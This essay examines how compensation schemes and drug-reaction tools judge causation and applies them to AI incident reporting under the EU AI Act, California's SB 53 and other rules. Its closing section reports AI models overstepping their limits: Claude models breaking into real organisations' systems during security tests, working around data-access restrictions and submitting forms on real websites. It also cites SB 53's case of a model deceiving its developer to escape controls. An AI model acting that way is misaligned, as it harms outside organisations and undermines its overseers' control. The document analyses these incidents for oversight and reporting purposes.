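The first part of the three-part test resembles general causation, and the second resembles specific causation. Timing alone is not enough. The vaccine must, on the balance of probabilities, be both a but-for cause of the injury and a substantial factor in it. But special masters may not demand scientific certainty. In *Andreu v. Sec'y. of Health & Human Servs., No. 2008-5184* (2009), the appeal court reversed a refusal of compensation because the special master had wanted conclusive proof in the medical literature. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit applied the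 test again in *Townsend v. HHS* (2026), a case about multiple sclerosis.

Either side can appeal to the Court of Federal Claims and then to the Federal Circuit. These courts decide questions of law for themselves but normally accept the special master's findings of fact. A claimant can also reject the result and sue, although the law limits such lawsuits.

By August 2026 the programme had compensated 13,310 claims and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, which helps to run it. The recent success rate is much higher, at 80% of decided claims (1,049 of 1,307) in the 2025 financial year. However, most compensated claims ended without a finding of causation. Of the 11,050 compensated claims filed between 2006 and 2024, 6,506 ended in settlements in which HHS did not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. HHS conceded another 4,010, and special masters or judges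 decided only 534 in the claimant's favour.

A separate programme covers COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency products. HHS staff decide its claims, and no court can hear an appeal. Most of the products have no injury table. By June 2026 the programme had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible (1.9%), according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some claims failed because the medical records never arrived, so the rate does not measure how often these products cause injury.

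The people who write an injury table have great influence. HHS added the shoulder injury in 2017, issued a rule in January 2021 to remove it, and later withdrew that rule. In 2026 HHS planned to propose a COVID-19 table. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* quotes a lawyer who feared that the health secretary could make a scientifically unsound choice and argue that no court could review it. A similar table for chatbots would first need good evidence that chatbots can cause the listed illnesses. Without it, the fund could pay many people who would have fallen ill anyway.

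### Scoring suspected drug reactions

Doctors and drug regulators have standard tools for judging whether a drug caused a patient's symptoms. One is the WHO-UMC categories, which the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden developed. The top three categories all require plausible timing.

- **Certain:** neither disease nor another drug can explain the event, it subsides plausibly after the drug is stopped, and it is a recognised and distinctive effect. If necessary, the event also returns when the patient takes the drug again.
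- **Probable:** another explanation is unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping the drug. Nobody has to test whether the event returns.
- **Possible:** disease or another drug could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations.

Two further categories are for cases that need more data and for reports that nobody can assess.

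The Naranjo score (Naranjo et al., 1981) replaces this overall judgement with ten questions. An answer of "don't know" always scores 0. The last column applies the questions to an invented man with a family history of psychosis, who becomes delusional after months of talking to a chatbot. His delusions grow as he uses it more and fade after he stops.

| Question | Yes | No | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
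| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it begin after the drug was given? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve after the drug was stopped or an antidote given? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the drug was given again? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
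| Was there a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 (psychiatrist's examination) |

A total of 9 or more makes the link definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. The man scores 4. If he had gone back to the chatbot and relapsed, he would score 6, making the link probable. But he would also score 4 if an unnoticed early illness had made him use the chatbot more, and he had stopped only once medication was working.

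In the missed-lump case, examiners A, B and C could all give the app a score of 3. Doctors already know that delay can make cancer fatal (+1), the death came after the app's answer (+2), the tumour could have killed the user anyway (−1), and the records confirm the death (+1). All three examiners would agree on "possible", because none of the questions covers the user's chance of surviving with prompt treatment.

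The score made raters more consistent in its first test. Two doctors and four pharmacists judged 63 suspected reactions. Kappa between pairs of raters was 0.21 to 0.40 when they used ordinary definitions of the categories, and 0.69 to 0.86 when they used the score. The WHO-UMC categories leave more to judgement, since raters must decide for themselves what counts as a plausible alternative.

### Judging whether a drug reaction was avoidable

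Researchers in Liverpool found the Naranjo score difficult to use in children and designed their own causation tool. They later built a second tool for judging whether a reaction was avoidable, a question close to the one that Danish and Swedish reviewers face. Its users follow a flow diagram to decide what the best available treatment guidance was and whether staff followed it. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool* (Bracken, Nunn and colleagues, 2017), two nurses, two pharmacists and two doctors used it on 50 cases.

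Overall kappa was only 0.31, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.75 for individual pairs of raters. Depending on the pair, raters differed by more than one category in 2% to 24% of cases, for example when one chose "not avoidable" and the other "definitely avoidable". Agreement was better for cancer drugs, which Bracken and colleagues attribute to the detailed protocols in that field. The raters did not receive the relevant guidelines, and some relied on memory, which was not always correct. It would be easy to test whether supplying the guidelines improves agreement.

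Working in groups did not help. On another 20 cases, individuals matched a senior panel's verdicts 54% of the time on average, while groups of three matched them 47% of the time. There were only three groups, so the difference may be due to chance.

These results suggest that an avoidability test will work best where a written standard specifies what should have happened. Most doctors would agree that a new lump needs an examination, but reviewers would find it harder to agree on what a chatbot should have said to a lonely user.

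### What happens when safety reports reach court

Some investigation systems are meant to prevent future accidents, not to decide compensation. Since October 2015, Japanese hospitals have had to investigate unexpected deaths that may have resulted from care. The system is supposed to be non-punitive, but Japanese law does not stop families from using the reports in a lawsuit. *Medical Accident Investigation System of Japan in Malpractice Litigation* examined 13 court judgments that used 15 such reports. Hospitals wrote 13 of the reports, and families supplied 12 of them to the court.

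Judges cited nine reports when deciding whether there had been negligence, and six of them contained material pointing to it. Four of the nine were linked to a court finding of negligence, so judges did not always follow the investigators. The study's kappas of 0.78 to 1.00 measure how consistently two researchers classified the reports and judgments. The study gives no kappa for agreement between investigators and judges.

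In at least three cases, a hospital's criticism of its own care helped to establish negligence. In one, a patient in physical restraints died of a blood clot. The hospital's report said that restrained patients must wear compression stockings to prevent clots, and the court cited the report in finding that the hospital had breached its duty. The court still dismissed the claim, possibly because the stockings might not have saved the patient.

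A hospital that expects its reports to be used this way has a reason to make them less candid. The study did not measure whether Japanese staff became less candid, and 13 judgments are a small sample. About half of Japanese malpractice cases settle, and hospitals with damaging reports have more reason to settle, so the judgments probably understate how much the reports matter.

The study recommends banning the reports from court while helping families obtain evidence in other ways. That help is essential, because families often have little evidence besides the reports. A similar compromise could work for AI developers. The law could protect their staff's written opinions about what went wrong but still require them to disclose logs, model versions and test results. The examiner for the family in the missed-lump case could then re-run the app without seeing the developer's analysis.

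### Whether leaving out blame makes decisions better

The schemes' reports do not show whether schemes are faster or cheaper than courts, because the reports do not compare the two on the same claims. French commissions took an average of 10.3 months from a complete application to an opinion in 2025, although the law allows them six. The medical experts' work alone took 5.6 months. ONIAM attributes the delay partly to a shortage of experts, and a scheme that ignored fault would still need experts to decide causation. Danish appeals took 7.2 months. The American vaccine programme takes two to three years and has more than 3,400 claims waiting.

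The vaccine programme also spends a lot on lawyers. In the 2025 financial year it paid claimants $142.9 million, plus $63.8 million towards their lawyers' fees and costs. Lawyers accounted for 31% of the total, up from 9% in 2015. Some of the increase probably reflects smaller awards, since many claims are now for shoulder injuries. The French scheme is easier to use, as its fund pays for the experts and about half of applicants have no lawyer, but the fund does not publish a comparable figure for total costs.

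There is little evidence that schemes decide similar cases in the same way. In 2025, one group of French commissions around Lyon accepted 62% of the claims on which it gave an opinion, while another group in the same area accepted 47%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the groups may have received different kinds of claim. The vaccine programme compensated 28% of the claims it decided from 2006 to 2015 and 77% over the next ten years. KFF attributes much of this increase to the expanded table and to mass dismissals of autism claims in 2011 and 2012, so reviewers may not have become more lenient.

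### Boundaries, awards and deterrence

Critics say these schemes draw arbitrary lines between injury and illness. A New Zealander disabled by treatment can claim from the accident scheme, while a neighbour with the same disability from a disease usually cannot. France excludes less serious injuries. A permanent impairment above 24% is one way to qualify, so a single percentage point can decide whether a patient is accepted. In 2025, the heads of the commissions rejected 1,522 applications that clearly met none of the severity thresholds. Experts can still disagree about cases near each cut-off, even when blame is not at issue.

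Awards can also be low. The American vaccine programme pays a fixed $250,000 for a death, a quarter of full damages in the missed-lump case. In Sweden, the average payment for an orthopaedic injury was 39,250 kronor in 2025, down from 50,700 in 2017 after adjusting for inflation. Löf takes the fall as a sign that injuries have become less serious. A scheme's average may also be low because it accepts many small claims that would never be worth taking to court, so a low average does not necessarily mean that individuals receive too little. France's average of €159,000 is much higher partly because its scheme admits only serious cases.

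Critics also worry that doctors and companies will take less care if someone else pays. Löf, who helps run long-standing safety programmes in areas such as childbirth and joint replacement, reports that avoidable injuries have fallen in those areas. This suggests that care can improve under a no-fault scheme, but it doesn't show that lawsuits would have achieved less. The way a scheme is funded also affects the incentive to prevent harm. The American programme charges 75 cents per dose however often a vaccine causes injury, and an AI fund that charged every developer the same amount per user would give them little financial reason to prevent harm. France preserves more of that incentive by making insurers pay when their clients are at fault.

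## What AI incident reports should say about cause

Medical-injury schemes decide what caused an injury months or years later, with a full file. A developer reporting an incident to a regulator may have only days, and may not yet know whether its system made any difference. Reporting rules therefore need to specify how strong the evidence of a causal link must be before a developer must report.

### The causal threshold in the EU's AI Act

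Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers (usually the developers) of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems are those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those built into some regulated products, such as lifts. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

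If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The missed-lump case would require this option, because no examiner could produce reliable survival figures within ten days.

A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or another listed harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets these words with a but-for test, under which a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have happened without it. In one example of an indirect link, which closely resembles the missed-lump case, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. Under this reading, the doctor's involvement does not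 excuse the developer from reporting.

The phrase "in its concrete form" suggests that bringing a death forward is enough. Examiner C put the probability that prompt treatment would have saved the user at only 6.25%, but on the earlier assumption about hastened deaths, the probability that the delay contributed to the death rose to 56.25%, so a developer that agreed with C about the tumour might still have to report the incident.

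The draft guidance describes the causal link as more probable than not, which is the ordinary civil standard of proof. That is stricter than the law, which requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, or a suspicion of one when someone has died. Guidance cannot change the law, so a developer would be unwise to rely on this part of the draft.

The European Commission also proposes to exempt incidents due to users' unexpected errors from reporting. A developer could decide that the doctor's failure to examine the lump was such an error, and report nothing. It would then settle a dispute about responsibility in its own favour before any regulator heard of the death. A safer rule would require the developer to report the death and let it describe the doctor's part.

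### Whether the duty applies yet

The European Commission published the draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, after the 2 August deadline set by Article 73. Its notice announcing them, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the passages on causation could still change.

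The starting date is less clear, but on paper the duty to report began on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act, postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. But under the amended *Article 113*, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the duty to report is in Chapter IX, under Article 73. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the amendments do not mention keep their original dates.

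The duty may have little effect in practice before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that determines which systems are high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the EU has postponed. A provider could reasonably argue that no system is high-risk until that rule applies. Even after the rule applies, a system of a type already on the market has no new obligations until its design changes significantly.

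The missed-lump app might fall outside Article 73. If it is a medical device, the AI Act requires its developer to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The developer would report the death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires only a "reasonably possible" causal relationship. So although the European Commission uses medical errors to explain indirect causation, developers would report many real errors of that kind to a different regulator under a different threshold. A general chatbot that answers health questions may be neither a medical device nor high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but a small company that builds an app on somebody else's model might have no duty to report the death.

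### Rules elsewhere

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a voluntary common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. Its definition of an incident is close to the EU's, and the European Commission says it wants to align the two wherever possible. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could have caused harm. This is useful when examiners disagree, because someone who shares C's doubts could still record the app's answer as a hazard, since nobody disputes that it was dangerous.

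California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so one user's death after bad medical advice would not qualify. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

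In the US, by contrast, companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, under a standing order that the federal road-safety regulator last amended in June 2025. Nobody has to decide first whether the system contributed. A company would have to report a crash like the one in *Benavides* even if it were sure that the driver was entirely to blame.

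| Rule | What triggers a report | Causal link needed first |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | Reasonable likelihood, or suspicion if someone died |
| OECD framework (voluntary) | Harm to which an AI system directly or indirectly led | Yes, but a hazard needs only potential harm |
| California's SB 53 | One of four critical safety incidents | For three of the four kinds |
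| US crash reporting | A crash soon after the driving system was on | No |

The American order avoids arguments about causation because crashes are fairly rare and the 30-second limit excludes most coincidences. Health chatbots have no equivalent trigger for reporting. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom one in a thousand dies of cancer each year. If every such death were reportable, the regulator would receive 100,000 reports a year, nearly all about people whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot. A workable trigger would also require something like a log or complaint showing that the chatbot gave a harmful answer about the same illness.

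### Why a report should need less proof than a judgment

Examiners A, B and C put the probability that the delay caused the user's death at 75%, 31.25% and 6.25%. If a report required the same proof as a lawsuit, the developer would report the death if it relied on A's estimate, but not if it relied on B's or C's.

Even A's figure might not be enough to require a report. After allowing for the chance that the user and the doctor would have ignored a correct answer, the probability that the wrong answer caused the death was 52.5%. The probability that the missing safeguard caused it was about 48%. A developer that investigated only the safeguard could honestly conclude that it did not have to file a report.

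The effect is worse when the same error reaches many people. On B's figures, 80 of every 100 wrongly reassured users die, 25 of them because of the delay. Each death, taken separately, has a 31.25% chance of being one of the 25, so a developer that applied the civil standard would report none of them. A regulator that received all 80 reports with their probabilities could add them up and see that the app had probably caused about 25 deaths:

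80 × 31.25% = 25

A court and a regulator also face different costs when they are wrong. If a court wrongly blames the developer in the missed-lump case, the developer loses $1,000,000. A needless report costs some staff time, and the developer can correct it later. We can express the best threshold as a formula:

threshold = cost of a needless report / (cost of a needless report + cost of a missed one)

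If missing a real case is nine times as bad as filing a needless report, the threshold is 10%. The developer should then report if it relies on A's or B's figures, but not if it relies on C's. If missing a real case is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and all three examiners' figures would support a report. Nobody has measured how bad either error is for AI, so the ratio is a matter of judgement, but a 50% threshold is justified only if the two errors are equally bad.

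If C is right about the tumours, the delay caused only five of those 80 deaths, so a low threshold gives the regulator 15 needless reports for each real one. The European Commission limits the reporting duty to serious incidents partly to keep authorities from receiving information they don't need to act on. Regulators can reduce the burden by letting a developer report cases with the same suspected defect together, since one investigation of the safeguard would cover all 80.

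Needless reports do much more harm if regulators react too strongly to them. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) that authorities may order measures within seven days of a report, including product withdrawals and recalls. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers therefore have a reason to report doubtful cases, but the threat of a recall discourages them from doing so. Authorities could reduce this conflict by requiring stronger evidence for a recall than for a report.

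### What incident reports can borrow from medicine

AI incident reports could grade how likely it is that the system caused the harm, as doctors do for suspected drug reactions, if each grade stood for a range of probabilities. "Doubtful" might mean below 10%, "possible" 10% to 50%, "probable" 50% to 90%, and "near-certain" above 90%. Without such ranges, examiners who disagree could all write "possible", as they could under the Naranjo score for drug reactions.

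The experience behind medical grades is harder to transfer to AI incidents. Someone assessing whether a drug caused a symptom can often find out how common the symptom is among people who have never taken the drug, and whether other patients have reacted the same way. For most harms linked to AI, nobody knows the equivalent rates. Until someone follows up a large number of graded incidents, an examiner's "probable" is an informed opinion that hasn't been checked against outcomes.

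A report also needs to state its baseline. Danish law, for example, compares the care a patient received with the care an experienced specialist would have given. Choosing a baseline is harder for AI because the product keeps changing. A drug has the same ingredients a year later, but the current version of an app may differ from the old one in dozens of ways. The best baseline is usually the version running at the time, with only the suspected fault corrected.

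Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission would count software updates, configuration changes, edits to log files and the overwriting of training data among the changes to consider. A developer should not leave a dangerous fault in place while officials read its report. It can notify them, save a copy of the faulty version and repair the live one on the same day.

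Using two or more independent reviewers works well for the medical part of an AI case because cancer specialists can estimate the user's chances from hospital records, which the developer does not control. Reviewers of the AI system usually depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication review. Knowing this, readers can give the review more weight, but they still can't tell what the reviewers would have found in the underlying records.

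Another review by METR, which evaluates AI models, was heavily redacted. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than investigating an incident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Incident reports should include a similar table so that outside examiners can see which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot check.

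If reviewers disagree, the report should give each one's estimate and reasons, as a medical panel's report should. Recording dissent this way takes little effort, and the practice needs almost no changes to work for AI incidents. The developer's engineers are in a more awkward position than outside doctors, because a dissenting opinion could help someone sue their employer. They should be able to submit their own statements instead of signing an agreed account.

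AI incident reports also need separate forms for cause and fault. In the missed-lump case, the causal form would record that the doctor did not examine the lump and include an estimate of what an examination would have changed. Whether the doctor was careless belongs on the fault form. Requiring this separation is easier than achieving it, because developers are often deciding what to admit while they are still working out what happened.

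Regulators of medicines can usually estimate how many people received a product. The American vaccine programme, for instance, collects a charge on each dose. A regulator that receives an AI incident report often does not know how many people used that version, or how many of them asked about a lump. Ten deaths among 1,000 such users would be much more alarming than ten among ten million. Crash reports have a similar weakness when they omit the distance the vehicles have driven. The developer can count its users more easily than anyone else, so an incident report should include the number who received a similar answer, or a statement that nobody has counted them.

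Finally, safety reports can be used in court against the organisations that write them. In Japan, hospitals' criticism of their own care has helped families prove negligence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear in its template for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant who obtained the report might still use the facts in it. If lawmakers also kept staff opinions out of court, claimants would depend even more on getting the logs and the old version of the system. A chatbot user may have no evidence except what the developer kept, whereas a hospital patient usually has medical records and a body that other doctors can examine.

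### A model report for the missed-lump case

The following report is invented, like the case, and uses the same figures as before. It is a second version; the developer filed the first version nine days after the family told it of the death. The first version contained only the conversation and the developer's reasons for suspecting a link.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Death from cancer. Doctors found the tumour nine months after the app's answer. |
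| What the system did | Told the user that a lump was harmless, and sent its report to the family doctor. The saved conversation confirms this. |
| System | The version, instructions and settings in use that day. The developer has kept a working copy. |
| Suspected fault | No safeguard to stop the app from calling a lump harmless |
| Baseline | The same version with the safeguard, urging an examination that week |
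| Re-runs | Harmful answer in 12 of 200 runs without the safeguard and 1 of 200 with it. Share prevented: about 92% (95% interval 37% to 99%). |
| Other people's acts | The doctor did not examine the lump. The user skipped a follow-up visit. |
| Chance that a correct answer would have led to prompt care | 70%. This rests on weak evidence about the user's and the doctor's habits. |
| Probability that the delay caused the death | A 75%, B 31.25%, C 6.25% |
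| Probability that the wrong answer caused the death | A 52.5% (probable), B 21.9% (possible), C 4.4% (doubtful) |
| Whether the delay hastened the death | Not yet estimated |
| Reasons for disagreement | The examiners disagree about survival with prompt treatment. C knows of no study in which treating this type of tumour nine months earlier helped. |
| Other users affected | Unknown. The developer is searching for similar answers to questions about lumps. |
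| Who investigated | The developer's staff did the re-runs, and no outsider has repeated them. The three examiners have no connection with the developer or the family. |
| Action taken | The developer notified the regulator, saved the old version and then added the safeguard. |
| What could change the estimates | Pathology slides, the user's appointment history, and the doctor's response to similar reports |

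The report contains no single verdict. A regulator can require the safeguard without one, because the re-runs are good evidence that it works and nobody disputes that calling a cancerous lump harmless is dangerous. A court would also need to settle the disagreement about the tumour.

An incident report should give the figures for the wrong answer next to those for the delay, since readers could easily mistake A's 75% for the probability that the app was responsible. All three calculations use the same 70%, so an error in it would move every examiner's result in the same direction, and agreement among the examiners would not correct it.

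A third version might follow after the examiners meet. In the earlier example, A lowered the probability that the delay caused the death from 75% to 60% because of a scan that B pointed out. The probability that the wrong answer caused the death would then fall from 52.5% to 42%, and A's grade would change from "probable" to "possible". The developer should keep the old figure beside the new one and mention the scan. If the developer replaced the old figure, a later reader could not tell whether A had seen new evidence or given in to pressure.

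### Anthropic's reports on its own models

During 2026 Anthropic published several accounts of its Claude models taking unauthorised actions on outside computer systems. The first, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July), described how models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both a failure of operational security and the models' own conduct. The security failure was a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment, which had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic described the models' conduct as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

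The unsealed test environment and the models' behavior both pass the but-for test. The models could not have reached anyone's real systems if the environment had been sealed, as everyone intended, and they would not have broken into those systems if they had stopped once there were signs that the systems were real. Asking which of the two was to blame is therefore a poor question, and dividing the cause into percentages would add little. The two causes need different fixes, though, because sealing the test environment prevents accidents there but doesn't change how the same model behaves when a customer deliberately gives it internet access.

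A separate incident suggests that the model's conduct matters even without such a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. One case is not enough to estimate how often this would happen. The models in all these tests also lacked the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, so the rate could be much lower in ordinary use.

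The number of known incidents rose from three to four as Anthropic kept looking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while preparing records for METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

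Anthropic was right to publish the correction, and the fourth incident might have stayed hidden if the company had not been preparing to share its records with outsiders. But finding four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search would catch unknown ones. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also used one of its own models to run the search, and that model might share blind spots with the models whose misconduct it was looking for.

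On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a broader group of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on access to data. Some involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason to withhold details from the public, but not from a reviewer who has agreed to keep them confidential.

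According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026), Anthropic also thought clearer instructions about permitted targets and actions might have prevented some of the failures. Investigators could test this by re-running the tasks with clearer instructions in a sealed copy of the environment. If the unwanted actions nearly disappeared, unclear instructions would be an important cause. The models might still have behaved badly, since ordinary users write unclear instructions every day.

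Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI's July incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission was questioning both companies by late November.

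An outside reviewer of the four security incidents would still need the complete transcripts, the exact model versions and the outside company's records of how it set up the environment. The reviewer could then repeat the runs in a sealed simulation, changing one thing at a time. For example, leaving out the statement that the models were in a simulation without internet access would help to show how much it contributed to the intrusions. Restoring the usual safeguards would show whether they would have stopped the intrusions.

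The reviewer should also test the search by planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. The affected organisations' server logs would provide another check, because they record what reached those systems whether or not Anthropic's search found it.
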